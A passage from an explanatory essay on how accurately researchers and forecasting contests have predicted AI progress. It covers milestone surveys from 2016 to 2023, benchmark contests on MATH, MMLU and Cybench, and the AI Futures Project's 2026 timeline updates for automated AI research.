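| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | no |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | yes |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | yes |

By Levermore's estimate, the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and ten had happened. They were less successful at predicting which ones. Of the eight milestones they had given at least an even chance, four had happened. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Six milestones happened that they had given less than an even chance, and most of those involved language or programming.

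Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21 and found it would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times as close. This supports their general sense of pace. But a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of particular fields therefore improved the score only slightly. Levermore's method may have hidden some of that knowledge, because it rounded probabilities down, treating a 45% forecast, for example, as 10%.

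The verdicts are also debatable. The survey asked when a well-resourced laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it tried, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had announced. Perhaps no such laboratory had seriously tried Angry Birds. Levermore also counted the Atari milestone, outplaying professional testers on all games, as unmet. In *Atari early*, AI Impacts thought it more likely than not that a laboratory could already do this, years before the median date of 2025. The transcription verdict seems generous, since speech recognisers still handled background voices badly in 2026.

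The researchers' largest error was probably in mathematics. They expected machines to match the best students in the Putnam competition in about 2050, and to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top journals in about 2060. AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared in November 2026, more than 30 years before the second date. That milestone also required machines to choose the theorems themselves, which solving a famous old problem doesn't demonstrate.

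### How later surveys moved

Researchers have repeated the question about high-level machine intelligence several times. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the 2019 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Survey | Date of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

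The expected date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also found that forecasts for many narrower milestones moved substantially earlier between 2022 and 2023.

The groups of respondents changed from survey to survey, so part of any change in the forecasts could come from who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) avoids this by also comparing answers from people who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for general AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be chance. In the same survey, forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier, so researchers can apparently become more optimistic about the next few benchmarks without expecting general AI sooner.

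### Contests on benchmark scores

From 2021, forecasting contests provided predictions from many people answering the same questions about benchmarks, which Brundage had lacked. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025.

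The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress expected to take three years had happened almost at once. On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both scores fell outside their 90% ranges. Their forecasts were closer on video recognition and slightly too optimistic on image recognition under deliberate attack. The platform limited the width of the ranges they could enter, which partly explains their overconfidence but not the 38-point miss.

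Extrapolation would not have made the MATH forecast accurate, because the benchmark was only months old. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error requires at least four yearly changes, and MATH had none. The benchmark's makers had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, which suggested that larger models would not be enough. Google's Minerva, the language model that set the new record, had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

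Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts he had registered in July 2022. The MATH record reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave.

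Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each would add, so he could check his reasoning as well as his answer. He had expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to help, and they did, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. The result also depended on the contest's ban on calculators, since a system that could run computer code reached 84.3% on MATH soon afterwards.

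Good general forecasters had no clear advantage. In a separate tournament in 2022, people with strong forecasting records on other subjects initially gave a 5% chance that the score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024, but it passed that level a year early. AI specialists in the tournament gave higher forecasts, and Steinhardt judged them more accurate, although some had probably heard about Minerva before they answered.

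The next large forecasting exercise was a survey about 2025, which *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
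|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents set aside the past trend because the tasks seemed hard or because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. This fits Brundage's experience that judgement is often a poor reason to depart from a trend. On RE-Bench, though, a few people predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8, the same mistake as extending the ImageNet trend line below its label noise.

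Forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. The respondents expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but their forecasts would still have been too low had they started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, because many expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. One participant, writing for Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

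In these contests, forecasts based on trends worked best over about a year, on benchmarks with some history and room left to improve. Judgement was most useful for spotting what a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or an approaching ceiling.

### From trends to dates for general AI

Forecasters now use trends to predict much larger changes. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, built a model to estimate when AI will automate programming. Its milestone is an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, such a system would need.

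The resulting dates have moved back and forth. At the end of 2025 the group pushed its forecasts later, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the group's new date for superintelligence as 2034. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

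In November 2026 the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* made a larger change. All its authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to take over AI research in the 22nd century, or in the 2090s at the earliest.

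The main new evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Progress that would have taken six years takes three at double speed, 4.6 at the low end of the range and two at the high end. If faster research also speeds up the next round of research, these dates spread further apart.

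In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the group's update but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. One reason for caution is that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date a lot.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, because automating AI research is a narrower goal than automating all work. But the AI Futures Project's 35–65% is still well above Erdil's 20%, even though it covers a period one year shorter.

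Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree less about where the benchmark curves are going than about what the curves measure, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between them. Someone who expects scores to rise as quickly as Lifland does can still expect general AI much later if they think the benchmarks leave out much of what real work requires. The 2025 survey could not settle the matter, because respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

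Evidence from outside the benchmarks is currently mixed. Revenue grew faster than even these unusually optimistic respondents predicted, which suggests customers found the systems useful. But in the company data that Naam collected, AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Both observations could be right, because revenue can rise quickly even if AI does only short tasks, provided enough people pay for them.
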